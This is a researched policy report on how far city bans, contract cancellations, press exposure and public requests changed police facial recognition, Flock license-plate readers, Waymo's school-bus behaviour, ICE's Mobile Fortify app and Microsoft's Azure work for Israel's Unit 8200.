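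Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, scanned faces in New Orleans. It now runs about 5,000 cameras on private property. About 200 of them compare passing faces with "hot lists" of some 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The system alerted officers to possible matches through a phone app. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) reports that Lagarde had no formal contract with the city and that officers signed up individually. The alerts played a role in dozens of arrests from 2023 on, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

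Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post exposed them. The pause began in the district that includes the French Quarter and went citywide a few weeks later, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Two council members then proposed legalizing live facial recognition for 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. One of them withdrew the proposal in August.

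The pause did not hold. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an April article for the ACLU, describes e-mails that local privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. In November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects to find, and on November 5 Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". Wollenweber found no order telling officers to stop. The department dismissed his complaints, arguing that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition.

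Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026. That is plausible, but Wollenweber has received no records from after November. Lagarde did tell NPR in December that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips because he keeps track of who they are looking for. On the outcome scale, the pause counts as a promise that may have changed some settings for a few months.

### Wording and enforcement

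A city can bar its police from running facial recognition software, from asking someone else to run it, or from using the results no matter how they get them. The rules described by EFF, The Markup and the Post's review show how much the wording varies.

| City | May police ask another agency for a search? | May they use a result that arrives unrequested? |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Yes, if a government runs the system | Yes, if a government runs the system |
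| Boston | No | Yes |
| San Francisco | No | Only if inadvertent, and they must log it |
| Berkeley | No | Generally no, and they must destroy it |
| Austin | Only in emergencies, with the city manager's approval | Only in emergencies, with the city manager's approval |

Austin has one of the strictest rules in the table and the most documented breaches, so strict wording does not guarantee compliance. Loose wording can still do harm, though. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) amended the city's ban seven months after it passed, mainly so that employees could keep phones with built-in face unlocking. The ban now covers facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, that might not cover a search that police ask a neighboring agency to run on its own computer, although the police conceded that such requests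 broke the law.

San Francisco lets any affected person sue the city for a court order and recover legal fees if they win. The person must first give the city written notice, and cannot sue if the department corrects the violation within 30 days. Oakland lets anyone sue, and a person whom the city subjected to facial recognition can get damages. In Brookline, Massachusetts, employees who break the rules face workplace discipline.

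Minneapolis bars evidence from court if police gathered it in violation of the ban. NACDL, the defense lawyers' association, counts three localities with this kind of remedy among those that regulate police surveillance. The remedy reduces officers' incentive to run a search, since an arrest is less useful if the case then collapses. But a defendant has to know about the search to challenge it, and in most places prosecutors need not disclose one. Police treat a match as a lead, then build the case on other evidence.

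### Neighbors, federal agents and suppliers

None of these cases documents a neighboring police force, federal agency or supplier changing its conduct because a city had banned facial recognition. Police in Leander ran facial recognition searches for Austin police. The fusion center near San Francisco told The Markup that the ban did not apply to it, and its director said his analysts pass on a potential match whenever they find one. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that the U.S. Marshals, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the state police kept receiving Project NOLA's alerts after the city's police had officially stopped.

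In 2023, Clearview's chief executive told customers that the company would restrict their ability to export search results, which could have made it harder for police in Leander to share results with Austin. But the e-mail cited harm to Clearview's business and the risk of mistakes, not city bans, and a Leander officer kept pasting images into e-mails. Larger suppliers halted sales to police in 2020, amid national protests over policing, so city bans can explain at most part of those decisions.

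### Indirect effects

State laws are the most promising way a city's ban might be extended to neighboring police, because a state can bind every police department in it. *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025) counts 15 states that limited police use by the end of 2024, up from a dozen in 2022. Montana and Utah require a warrant, while Maryland restricts searches to serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches. Texas, California and Louisiana are not among the 15, which helps explain why police in Austin, San Francisco and New Orleans could find willing partners so easily. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired in January 2023.

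It is unclear how much the city bans contributed to other limits on facial recognition. Oregon passed the first state limit in 2017, two years before San Francisco's ban, and states kept adding rules after cities had stopped passing bans. Massachusetts is the most likely example of cities influencing a state, since Boston, Northampton and other municipalities adopted bans around the time the state wrote its own restrictions. Other rules came from court cases. Detroit's police agreed to stricter procedures to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a false match, and a New Jersey appeals court required disclosure to defendants. Wrongful arrests would have drawn attention to the technology even without city bans.

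The clearest indirect effect is disclosure. San Francisco's ordinance requires departments to report on their surveillance technology every year, and the five requests became public through one of these reports. Bans may also have helped to keep live facial recognition rare, since police departments have avoided it for fear of a backlash. But that reluctance is older than the bans. Stanley traces it to a failed 2001 trial in Tampa, where the system did not identify a single person from the police database.

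### The case against the bans

Police and their allies argue that the bans let dangerous people go free. Before the 2019 vote, San Francisco's police union sent supporters a form letter to forward to lawmakers. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, said police need the technology for events like the January 6 riot at the Capitol. Kirkpatrick cites the escape of ten men from the New Orleans jail in May 2025. The state police sent the men's details to Project NOLA, whose cameras found two of them in the French Quarter in less than ten minutes, which led to one arrest.

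These are single successes, and by the time of the Post's review there had also been at least seven wrongful arrests, six of them of Black people. Neither side has shown how many more crimes a city solves with facial recognition than without it. Ricky Burgess, then a Pittsburgh council member, objected for a different reason, calling his city's ban "window dressing" because the police could still use the state's system. The two objections are in tension, because a ban can keep police from solving many crimes only if they can't easily get a search elsewhere.

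Kirkpatrick also argues that the city should run its own system, because it cannot protect privacy through a private business. That would at least put the hot lists under public rules. But a Louisiana law that took effect in August 2025 makes it a crime for local officials to refuse formal requests from immigration agents. The ACLU of Louisiana warns that state or federal authorities could demand whatever the city builds. Lagarde says he would refuse to search for ICE, though the ACLU points out that ICE could subpoena his data. The council has not built a public system or clearly barred police from using the private one. *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, in Current Affairs, reported in August 2026 that new cameras were still going up.

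## Contract records: cities that refuse to buy

A city's ban on a technology binds only its own staff, but canceling a contract also deprives the supplier of revenue, and the supplier may respond by changing what it sells to everyone else. Flock Safety, the license plate reader company, is the best test of this because hundreds of local governments have dropped it since the start of 2025.

### How a refusal can reach past the buyer

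Refusing to buy most obviously puts pressure on a vendor through lost revenue, but most cities are too small for the loss to matter. Santa Cruz, California, had eight Flock cameras. Sacra's *Flock Safety* estimates the price at $2,400 a year per camera, and Police1 gives $3,500 as the top of the range. Santa Cruz was therefore worth at most $28,000 a year to a company whose current subscriptions are worth $500 million a year.

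A departing city also takes its cameras out of the network, so other customers' searches return a little less. Coverage is a large part of what Flock sells. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, Providence police searched more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the suspect's car had passed them 14 times that month (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). But the loss is mostly local, since eight missing cameras in Santa Cruz matter to hardly anyone except a detective following a car through that city.

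The third route is example. When a council cancels a contract, campaigners in other towns can use its audit results and recorded vote. Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras in August 2026 although it had found no misuse of its own system. The city cited misuse elsewhere in Arizona and around the country (Stieber, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*). Tempe may have been reacting more to the news than to other cities' votes, but the two influences are hard to separate.

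### Counting the cancellations

Nobody keeps an official count of these cities. NPR made an early one in February 2026, in a story Michigan Public ran as *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Common Dreams (2026) reported the next count, by a project called Ban Flock Cameras. The largest totals come from Secure Justice, the group suing San Francisco over its facial recognition searches. They appear in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) and in Overcash's commentary *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (2026). The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, keeps a separate database.

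| Period | Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to February 2026 | At least 30 | Localities that canceled Flock or turned its cameras off | Michigan Public |
| August 2021 to May 2026 | 82, including 39 in 2026 | Flock contracts ended | Common Dreams |
| 2021 to August 2026 | 214, including 90 in August 2026 | Cities and counties that dropped Flock | TechSpot |
| Up to August 2026 | More than 100 | Jurisdictions that canceled with any plate reader company | Stieber |
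| January to early December 2026 | Nearly 300 | State and local governments that canceled or did not renew | Overcash |

The two August totals depend heavily on method. The Institute for Justice covers every plate reader company but lists about half as many cases as Secure Justice lists for Flock alone. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions as well as terminations, and dates each case by the vote or announcement, which can come long before the cameras are turned off. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* that some police departments unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. All three groups campaign against the cameras, so they have a reason to look hard for cancellations and less reason to remove a city that starts using them again.

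The acceleration is too large for the method to explain, though. About eight contracts ended each month in early 2026, and 90 jurisdictions left in August.

Nearly 300 departures is about 6 percent of Flock's more than 5,000 client police agencies. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Gioino in August that the customer base was growing at ten times the rate of churn. The public totals for police agencies don't show that growth. NPR reported more than 5,000 in February, and in October the Guardian reported more than 4,800, plus nearly 1,000 businesses, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Flock Safety to Cut About 18% of Staff After Buyout Program* (2026). Both totals are approximate, and Langley may have been counting businesses and homeowners' associations.

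Flock's revenue also grew very fast at first, then more slowly. Sacra estimates that recurring revenue rose from $285 million at the end of 2024 to $469 million a year later and $500 million by March 2026. In October, voluntary departures cut the staff by 18 percent, and on December 2 Flock announced that it would lay off another 28 percent (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). The company blamed slower growth than it had expected. Overcash points out that nobody outside the company knows how much of the slowdown is political.

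Annual revenue of $500 million spread over 5,000 agencies and 1,000 companies is roughly $83,000 per customer. If the 300 governments that left were average customers, the company lost about $25 million a year, or 5 percent of its revenue. That would hurt, but it wouldn't by itself explain the loss of more than a quarter of its staff. A company that had hired for growth of 65 percent a year would be hurt more by the cities that never signed, which none of these trackers include. Eureka, California, appears to be one such city.

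### Three cities

In November 2025, Santa Cruz learned that Flock had enabled a national search feature on the city's license plate cameras, which let agencies outside California search them. State law forbids cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. A new residents' group, Get the Flock Out, then found that state agencies had searched the city's cameras roughly 4,000 times on behalf of federal law enforcement between June and October, according to KQED's *As Federal Surveillance Grows, Santa Cruz Axes Powerful License Plate Readers*. Council member Susie O'Hara described the killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026 as a turning point. On January 13, the council voted 6–1 to end the contract. By March, the eight cameras were out of use, and the city had announced no replacement.

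Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, had been more careful from the start. Its police chief designed the program to bar out-of-state sharing and access for immigration enforcement. According to Lee's *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras*, an audit showed that Flock's system had not enforced those rules and that federal agencies had gained access. The city shut down all 30 cameras, and days later, in February 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. Mayor Emily Ramos said the city wanted residents to see it hold a vendor to its terms and could not accept one that broke state law.

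Los Angeles was a much bigger customer, with 138 cameras. Its agreement with Flock lapsed in June 2026, and in July the police department announced that it would not renew because of concerns about who owned the data. The department lost access to Flock's records. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers* that it was negotiating a new agreement less than a week later. The department wanted to own everything the cameras collect and to bar Flock from sharing the data or training AI on it. It still had plate data from two other suppliers, Axon and Motorola.

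On the outcome scale, Santa Cruz and Mountain View ended one use, while Los Angeles, which was bargaining, had only paused one supplier. A tracker that counts non-renewals would treat all three the same. Displacement from the two smaller cities is unknown, since drivers who leave town still pass other cities' cameras.

### Other suppliers

A city can drop Flock and still use license plate readers. Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension of its Flock contract in May 2025 over privacy concerns, and less than a year later the city gave Axon a one-year, $150,000 contract for the same kind of camera. Overcash describes this as a change of vendor. Fitchburg, Wisconsin, decided not to renew its Flock contract for 2027 and gave its police 120 days to find another provider. Its mayor told Lee that the city was "not against the technology".

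Switching from Flock to another supplier replaces one set of cameras with another, but it may reduce immigration searches. Agents found Flock useful because one query could cover thousands of towns, so a city that moves to a supplier with a smaller network, or with sharing turned off, limits what they can search. The city could also end up worse off. *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) cites experts who say some competitors are less transparent about data collection than Flock. The most useful figure would be a count separating the cities that went without plate readers from those that changed supplier, but none has been published.

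### What Flock changed, and why

Flock has changed its product several times since early 2025. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) includes the city of Santa Cruz's list of changes for California agencies: Flock turned off the national search tool, removed the option of sharing one-to-one with agencies in other states, and added filters that block searches mentioning ICE, the Border Patrol or immigration. Flock also ended its pilot programs with federal immigration agencies. In states whose laws forbid such searches, its keyword filters cover reproductive health care as well as immigration. It later required officers to pick an offense type from a menu before searching, but O'Hara objected that an officer could pick a more "palatable" offense.

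The widest change came in August 2026, when Flock cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven and made misuse detection mandatory for every customer (Flock Safety, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). The seven-day period is only a default, and each customer can still choose its own. One of the Los Angeles agreements had Flock keeping data for five years.

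State law best explains the California changes and the filters, because Flock applied them only where a statute required them. The timing also fits. Flock told Santa Cruz that the out-of-state access had stopped on February 11, apparently in 2025, nine months before the city learned that it had existed. If that is right, Flock ended the access before almost all of the cancellations.

Press exposure explains the end of the federal pilots. Before the Colorado reporting, Langley had denied having federal contracts. Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, also credits press coverage, including 404 Media's, with starting the national argument over the cameras. Cox works for 404 Media and has an interest in that conclusion, but residents brought up the outlet's stories at council meetings.

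The cancellations most plausibly influenced the August 2026 changes, which applied to every customer, including those in states with no relevant law. Times Republican's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that Flock made the changes as communities were pulling out and lawmakers of both parties were proposing restrictions. The cancellations were not the only cause, though. Mandatory misuse detection looks like a response to the arrests of police officers for using Flock to follow wives and girlfriends. The causes can also reinforce each other. In Santa Cruz, the council canceled after an audit exposed the sharing, which state law prohibited.

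Flock's national network is still running. On the outcome scale all of this is changed settings or terms.

### Ring's decision to drop Flock

Businesses can also refuse to deal with a supplier. In October 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced a partnership that would have let police request video from Ring owners through Flock's software. In February 2026 Ring ran a Super Bowl ad for a different feature, which searches neighbors' cameras for lost dogs. Many viewers found it creepy, and on February 12 the companies canceled the partnership.

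Neither Ring nor Flock blamed the advertisement. Ring told Gioino that the integration would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and that the decision was joint. Flock said that it had nothing to do with the advertisement and hadn't known it was coming. Flock Safety's press release, *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026), gives a somewhat different reason, that the companies decided after Flock had talked at length with customers, officials and community groups about accountability and lawful use.

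The timing makes public reaction the most likely cause of Ring's decision to drop the integration, though a project already behind schedule would have been easier to drop. The integration had never gone live, so the decision did not end any existing use. Its effect on cities is also easy to overstate. In December, two months before the advertisement, the council in Flagstaff, Arizona, was already debating whether to keep its cameras, though the city is often listed among those that followed Ring's lead.

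### How large a coalition would need to be

Cities that acted together could threaten a supplier with a larger loss than any one of them could alone. Their leverage would also depend on what they asked for, because a concession can cost the supplier money too. For example, other police departments may want the feature that the cities want removed.

Let s be the coalition's share of the supplier's revenue, and k the share of its remaining revenue that the supplier would lose by agreeing. Let p be the revenue that leaves if the supplier refuses, as a multiple of the coalition's own business. If every member leaves, p is 1. It is lower if some are bluffing and higher if other cities follow them out. Refusing costs the supplier s × p, and agreeing costs (1 − s) × k, so agreeing is cheaper when:

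**s > k/(k + p)**

The table applies this to $500 million of revenue and customers worth $83,000 each. The values of k and p are invented.

| Demand and response | k | p | Share needed | Revenue | Average customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter searches in one state; all members leave if refused | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | $2.5 million | 30 |
| End national search everywhere; all members leave if refused | 5% | 1 | 4.8% | $24 million | 290 |
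| The same; only a quarter leave | 5% | 0.25 | 17% | $83 million | 1,000 |
| The same; each departure prompts another of equal size | 5% | 2 | 2.4% | $12 million | 150 |

A few dozen cities are enough to win a concession that costs Flock little, which may be why filters for particular states came early. Getting Flock to end national search is much harder. Cox describes the national database as one of Flock's main attractions for police, so the true k could be well above 5 percent. If k were 20 percent, the coalition's members would have to account for a sixth of Flock's revenue, even if they all kept their word.

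The nearly 300 governments that left Flock in 2026 are about as many as the second row requires, but they weren't a coalition. They left at different times for different reasons, and many made no demand that Flock could have met. Hirschman's worry about exit applies here, because the cities that left can now bargain only by offering to come back.

A state government can halt spending on a vendor in a day, while a coalition would have to organize buyers to do the same. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas agencies to pause funding for Flock cameras. The Texas Tribune identified $10.9 million in grants for camera subscriptions running into 2027, about what 130 average customers pay in a year. Flock let some affected customers keep using their cameras free for 90 days, and offered some a penalty-free exit from their contracts if the money did not return. Abbott had authority over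 the grants, so he did not need to regulate Flock.

### Sanctuary contracting

Richmond, Berkeley and Oakland, all in California, passed sanctuary contracting ordinances in 2018 and 2019 that bar each city from buying from companies that provide ICE with certain services, such as supplying data. The ordinances allow exceptions when the city finds no reasonable alternative.

No company is publicly known to have given up its ICE work to keep these cities' business. The formula suggests why. For a large data broker, s is tiny because only three cities' subscriptions are at stake, the exceptions lower p further, and k is large because the company would lose a federal agency as a customer. The ordinances are also a poor fit for Flock, which says it has no contract with ICE. Much of the data that immigration agents got from its cameras came through searches by other police departments. KQED reported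 that Oakland, which has such an ordinance, recently expanded its use of Flock cameras.

The rules do keep a city's own money away from ICE's suppliers, so if that is the aim, they succeed whether or not any supplier changes its behavior.

### Conditions instead of refusal

A city can also keep a vendor and negotiate the terms. Boston's police department and the Massachusetts ACLU demanded changes to Flock's standard agreement, which gave the company a "worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free" license to disclose an agency's data for investigations. Dunwoody, Georgia, delayed its renewal twice and negotiated extra safeguards before signing. Flagstaff's police first left the national and statewide search networks, kept sharing with two local agencies and cut data retention to 14 days. The council still ended the contract because residents no longer trusted the company.

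Negotiating alone is slow, and small cities have little expertise to draw on. The GovAI Coalition, which San José started in 2023, is a group of public agencies that tries to solve this by writing shared documents for buying AI. These include a fact sheet for suppliers to fill in and a vendor agreement with standard terms that agencies can attach to their contracts.

Hundreds of agencies have joined, but joining does not commit an agency to use the agreement, and membership doesn't show how many suppliers have accepted it. There is no good public count of signed agreements. San José is itself a Flock customer. Measuring the effect would require counting the contracts that contain the terms, the suppliers that refused them, and how often agencies bought from those suppliers anyway. Suppliers have no financial reason to make costly concessions to an agency that always buys anyway.

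Conditions also need checking. Mountain View had exactly the terms it wanted, and the system ignored them.

### The case for keeping the cameras

Police value plate readers because a car is often the only lead. In the Brown University case, investigators began with a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. The cameras gave them the plate number, which led to a rental company and then to the suspect's storage unit in New Hampshire. Officials in cities that canceled often concede that the cameras are useful. Flagstaff's deputy police chief called them "such a valuable piece of technology", and Tempe's mayor agreed that they had helped officers.

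Dunwoody's mayor, Lynn Deutsch, makes the economic argument for the cameras. The city has 51,000 residents and three million square feet of retail space, and 85 percent of its crime happens in the commercial core. Deutsch told Lee that the city had lost stores and hundreds of jobs to shoplifting. West Hollywood renewed its contract unchanged despite angry meetings. One lawyer suggested that its council hesitated because the county sheriff, who polices the city, had come to rely on the cameras.

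The statistical evidence is much weaker than the individual cases. According to Contrary Research's *Flock Safety*, San Marino, California, reported a 70 percent reduction in crime with the cameras. That before-and-after figure has no comparison city, and a town that buys cameras after a bad run of burglaries would probably see some fall without them. Langley's estimate that Flock helps solve a million crimes a year, which Police1 repeats, is hard to believe if it means police would not have solved those crimes otherwise. By the FBI's figures, American police clear very roughly 1.4 million violent and property crimes a year. Flock could still have played some part in a million cases of all kinds.

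An early randomized trial in northern Virginia, by Cynthia Lum and colleagues (2011), found that patrols with plate readers did not measurably reduce crime in the places they visited. But the trial used only a few readers on patrol cars, so it is weak evidence about a fixed network of 120,000 cameras. The cancellations could now provide better evidence, because hundreds of places have switched off the same system on known dates while similar places kept it. Researchers could compare vehicle thefts and clearance rates in the two groups, much as Hausman compared counties with and without sanctuary policies. They would first need to correct the tracker's dates, since a vote can come weeks or months before a camera stops recording.

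## Case histories of public requests and pressure on companies

Towns that dropped Flock can be compared with towns that kept it, but most pressure on AI deployers involves a single case with no comparison group, such as one school district writing to one robotaxi company or one newspaper exposing one cloud contract. The evidence is then a case history, which is read by putting the events in order.

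The most important dates are those of the request, the company's or agency's reply, and any change in its conduct. A request can't have caused an earlier change, and anything else that happened between the request and a later change is another possible cause.

Published cases also make requests look more successful than they are, because reporters are more likely to cover a concession than an unanswered letter. In a hypothetical example, 200 groups write to companies and ten get what they asked for. If reporters cover eight of the ten successes and ten of the 190 failures, a reader who counts the 18 published cases will conclude that requests work 44 percent of the time, when the true rate is 5 percent. The best-known AI cases all drew national coverage, so even the failures among them are unusually prominent.

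### Waymo and the Austin school district

Austin's school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass while the stop arm is out, but no bus driver had reported a Waymo car. The district's police checked the footage only after a Waymo in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The Atlanta incident had also prompted a federal investigation.

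On November 20, 2025, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. In one case, a car drove past a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers gave Waymo until the close of business to agree to keep its cars off the road during bus hours.

Waymo declined the district's request. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo said publicly in December that it would not suspend service. The request was expensive for Waymo because those hours include both rush hours, and the district controlled nothing that Waymo needed.

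The letter could not have caused the software fix. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had finished updating every affected car on November 17, three days before the letter. The December recall covered the same update, so it added no new software. The district's earlier complaints may have sped up the fix, but the federal investigation already gave Waymo a strong reason to act.

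The district's videos had more effect than its demand. After asking its first questions about the letter, NHTSA issued a 12-page document on December 3 that gave Waymo until January 20 to respond. Waymo announced the recall on December 5. The updated software was already installed, but the recall mattered because it made Waymo's own update a formal remedy that a regulator can judge.

The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one from the morning of January 12, 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car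 drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

A software update to the driving system would not necessarily prevent that kind of mistake, because a person had answered the car's appropriate question incorrectly. The NTSB made both Waymo and the school district parties to its investigation, so the district now has a formal role in one inquiry into a company it cannot regulate.

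NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 replaced its original evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) summarizes the filing, in which the agency reports that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The fix therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The original evaluation may have covered many more school weeks after the update than before it, and NHTSA has not published the total or the weekly rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, the cars have probably improved, though less careful checking of the footage would produce the same record.

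On the outcome scale, the request that Waymo stop running its cars during school bus hours rates as "no change." The cars' handling of school buses rates as "changed settings," mainly as a result of federal pressure. Displacement doesn't apply because the cars never left. In October 2026, Claims Journal carried reports that Waymo planned to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000.

### Mobile Fortify

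The Austin district benefited from a regulator that was already interested, but the senators who objected to Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning phone app that ICE agents use, had no such regulator to turn to.

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, on September 11, 2025, demanding that ICE stop using the Mobile Fortify app until it answered questions about it. The questions included who built the app, when agents began using it, whether ICE had tested its accuracy, what law allowed its use inside the country, and how long ICE kept the images. ICE did not reply by the October 2 deadline, according to Biometric Update's *Senators demand ICE halt use of Mobile Fortify app*.

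Markey and three other senators repeated the demand on November 3 and set a new deadline a week later. By then they had better evidence, because three videos on social media appeared to show agents scanning people's faces on the street. In one, a young man tells agents he has no identification on him. One agent asks "can you do a facial?", and another points a phone at his face.

Individual senators have no authority over ICE. Congress can change the law or cut the agency's budget, and a committee majority can issue a subpoena. Markey's party was in the minority in both chambers. The four senators could withhold their votes, but ICE did not need them.

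In February 2026 Markey, fellow senators Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, and Representative Pramila Jayapal tried to turn the request into law by introducing the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that endorsed the bill, says it would bar immigration officers from acquiring or using facial recognition and require the deletion of data already collected. Affected people and state attorneys general could sue over violations. The bill had little chance in a Congress with Republican majorities, but its sponsors were appealing to the one body that can command ICE.

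The app has meanwhile spread. In June, Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE planned to give the app, which checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face, to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) describes a plan covering more than 1,200 local police departments in 32 states, with a database of 250 million records. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already had it.

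That counts as no change on the outcome scale, and use has grown since the first letter. The senators' publicity could not embarrass ICE into a concession, as it might have a company, because the agency's superiors wanted agents to scan faces.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service for several years. The project began after a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's then commander, Yossi Sariel, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Microsoft kept up to 8,000 terabytes of the data in the Netherlands.

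Microsoft employees had protested against the company's work for the Israeli military since 2024, under the name No Azure for Apartheid. Some of them interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025. The order of what followed is the main evidence about who moved the company:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 15, 2025 | Microsoft says two reviews found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza |
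| August 6, 2025 | The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reveals the phone call archive |
| Days later | Unit 8200 appears to move the data out of the Netherlands |
| August 15, 2025 | Microsoft hires the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review |
| September 25, 2025 | Microsoft announces that it has cut off some of the unit's services |
| June 4, 2026 | Microsoft ends the inquiry and announces changes to its procedures |

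The protests alone led to a review that cleared the company. In that May statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees and that the Israeli ministry of defense had not broken its terms of service. It also said it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers. Microsoft does not read what customers store on Azure either, so it would have had difficulty discovering the archive by itself.

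Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he thanked the paper and said that its sources had "information we could not access". The Guardian's reporters, Davies and Abraham (2025), wrote in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* that the decision to block the technology resulted directly from their investigation. Reporters have an interest in saying so, but Microsoft's own account nearly agrees.

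The staff campaign still deserves some credit. Protesters occupied Smith's office in late August, a month before the cut-off, and Microsoft fired several of the people involved. Smith announced the decision in a message to employees that began by acknowledging how many of them cared about it. A company that needs to recruit and keep engineers has reason to fear a long dispute with them, and outside petitioners cannot create that kind of dispute. Most likely, press reporting made the facts undeniable, and the staff campaign made it harder for Microsoft to wait for the controversy to pass.

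Microsoft's contract terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so once it accepted the facts, it could disable the services without anyone's permission. The protesters and reporters had no say over Unit 8200, but they could influence Microsoft, which did.

The surveillance probably continued. The unit had apparently moved its archive about seven weeks before the cut-off, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to use Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's largest cloud competitor. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, also mentions the reported plan to move to a competing cloud. When a company takes weeks to act on a public accusation, the customer has time to move its data elsewhere.

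For Microsoft, this counts as one use ended, since it stopped hosting one project for one unit. For the deployer, Unit 8200, a better grade is changed terms with likely displacement, because no public evidence suggests that it stopped recording calls. The unit did lose some Microsoft AI services, and moving so much data in a hurry must have caused it some trouble or expense.

Davies and Abraham call Microsoft's decision to disable some services the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. The rest of Microsoft's business with Israel's defense ministry continued. No Azure for Apartheid welcomed the decision but complained to the Wall Street Journal that the company had disabled only "a small subset of services" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

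Human Rights Watch (2025) then called the cut-off an important first step and urged Microsoft to review all its dealings with the Israeli authorities. Microsoft said it would answer a joint letter from rights groups by the end of October. On May 7, 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International and others wrote again, asking the company to publish the findings of its investigation and suspend business tied to serious abuses. EFF, which also signed, says the letter was sent just before reports that Microsoft had fired its general manager for Israel.

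Four weeks later, Microsoft published its summary. The company had promised in August 2025 to publish its factual findings, so the timing alone does not show that the letter prompted the summary. The new measures are procedural. Microsoft will strengthen its reviews before signing national security contracts, look again at how it manages employees who hold foreign security clearances, review its policies periodically, and give employees more guidance. Employees can now report misuse of its technology through an anonymous channel.

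The reporting channel may be the most useful of the June measures, because Microsoft's May 2025 review missed something that people with inside knowledge told reporters. The other measures are closer to a promise than to a change in how the technology is used. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes the June measures as new controls on work with national security agencies. Microsoft still sells the Israeli ministry software, cloud storage and AI translation.

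### The 2020 halt in facial recognition sales

Microsoft had stopped supplying a controversial customer before. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on facial recognition within four days of each other. Campaigners often cite this as proof that public pressure works.

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published records showing that Amazon sold its face-matching service, Rekognition, to police in Orlando, Florida, and to the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon. Dozens of civil rights groups and some of Amazon's employees and shareholders asked the company to stop. That July the ACLU used Rekognition to compare photographs of every member of Congress with a set of mug shots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the software's confidence threshold at 80 percent, when police should use 99 percent. Dozens of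 AI researchers signed another request in 2019, but Amazon kept selling the service to police.

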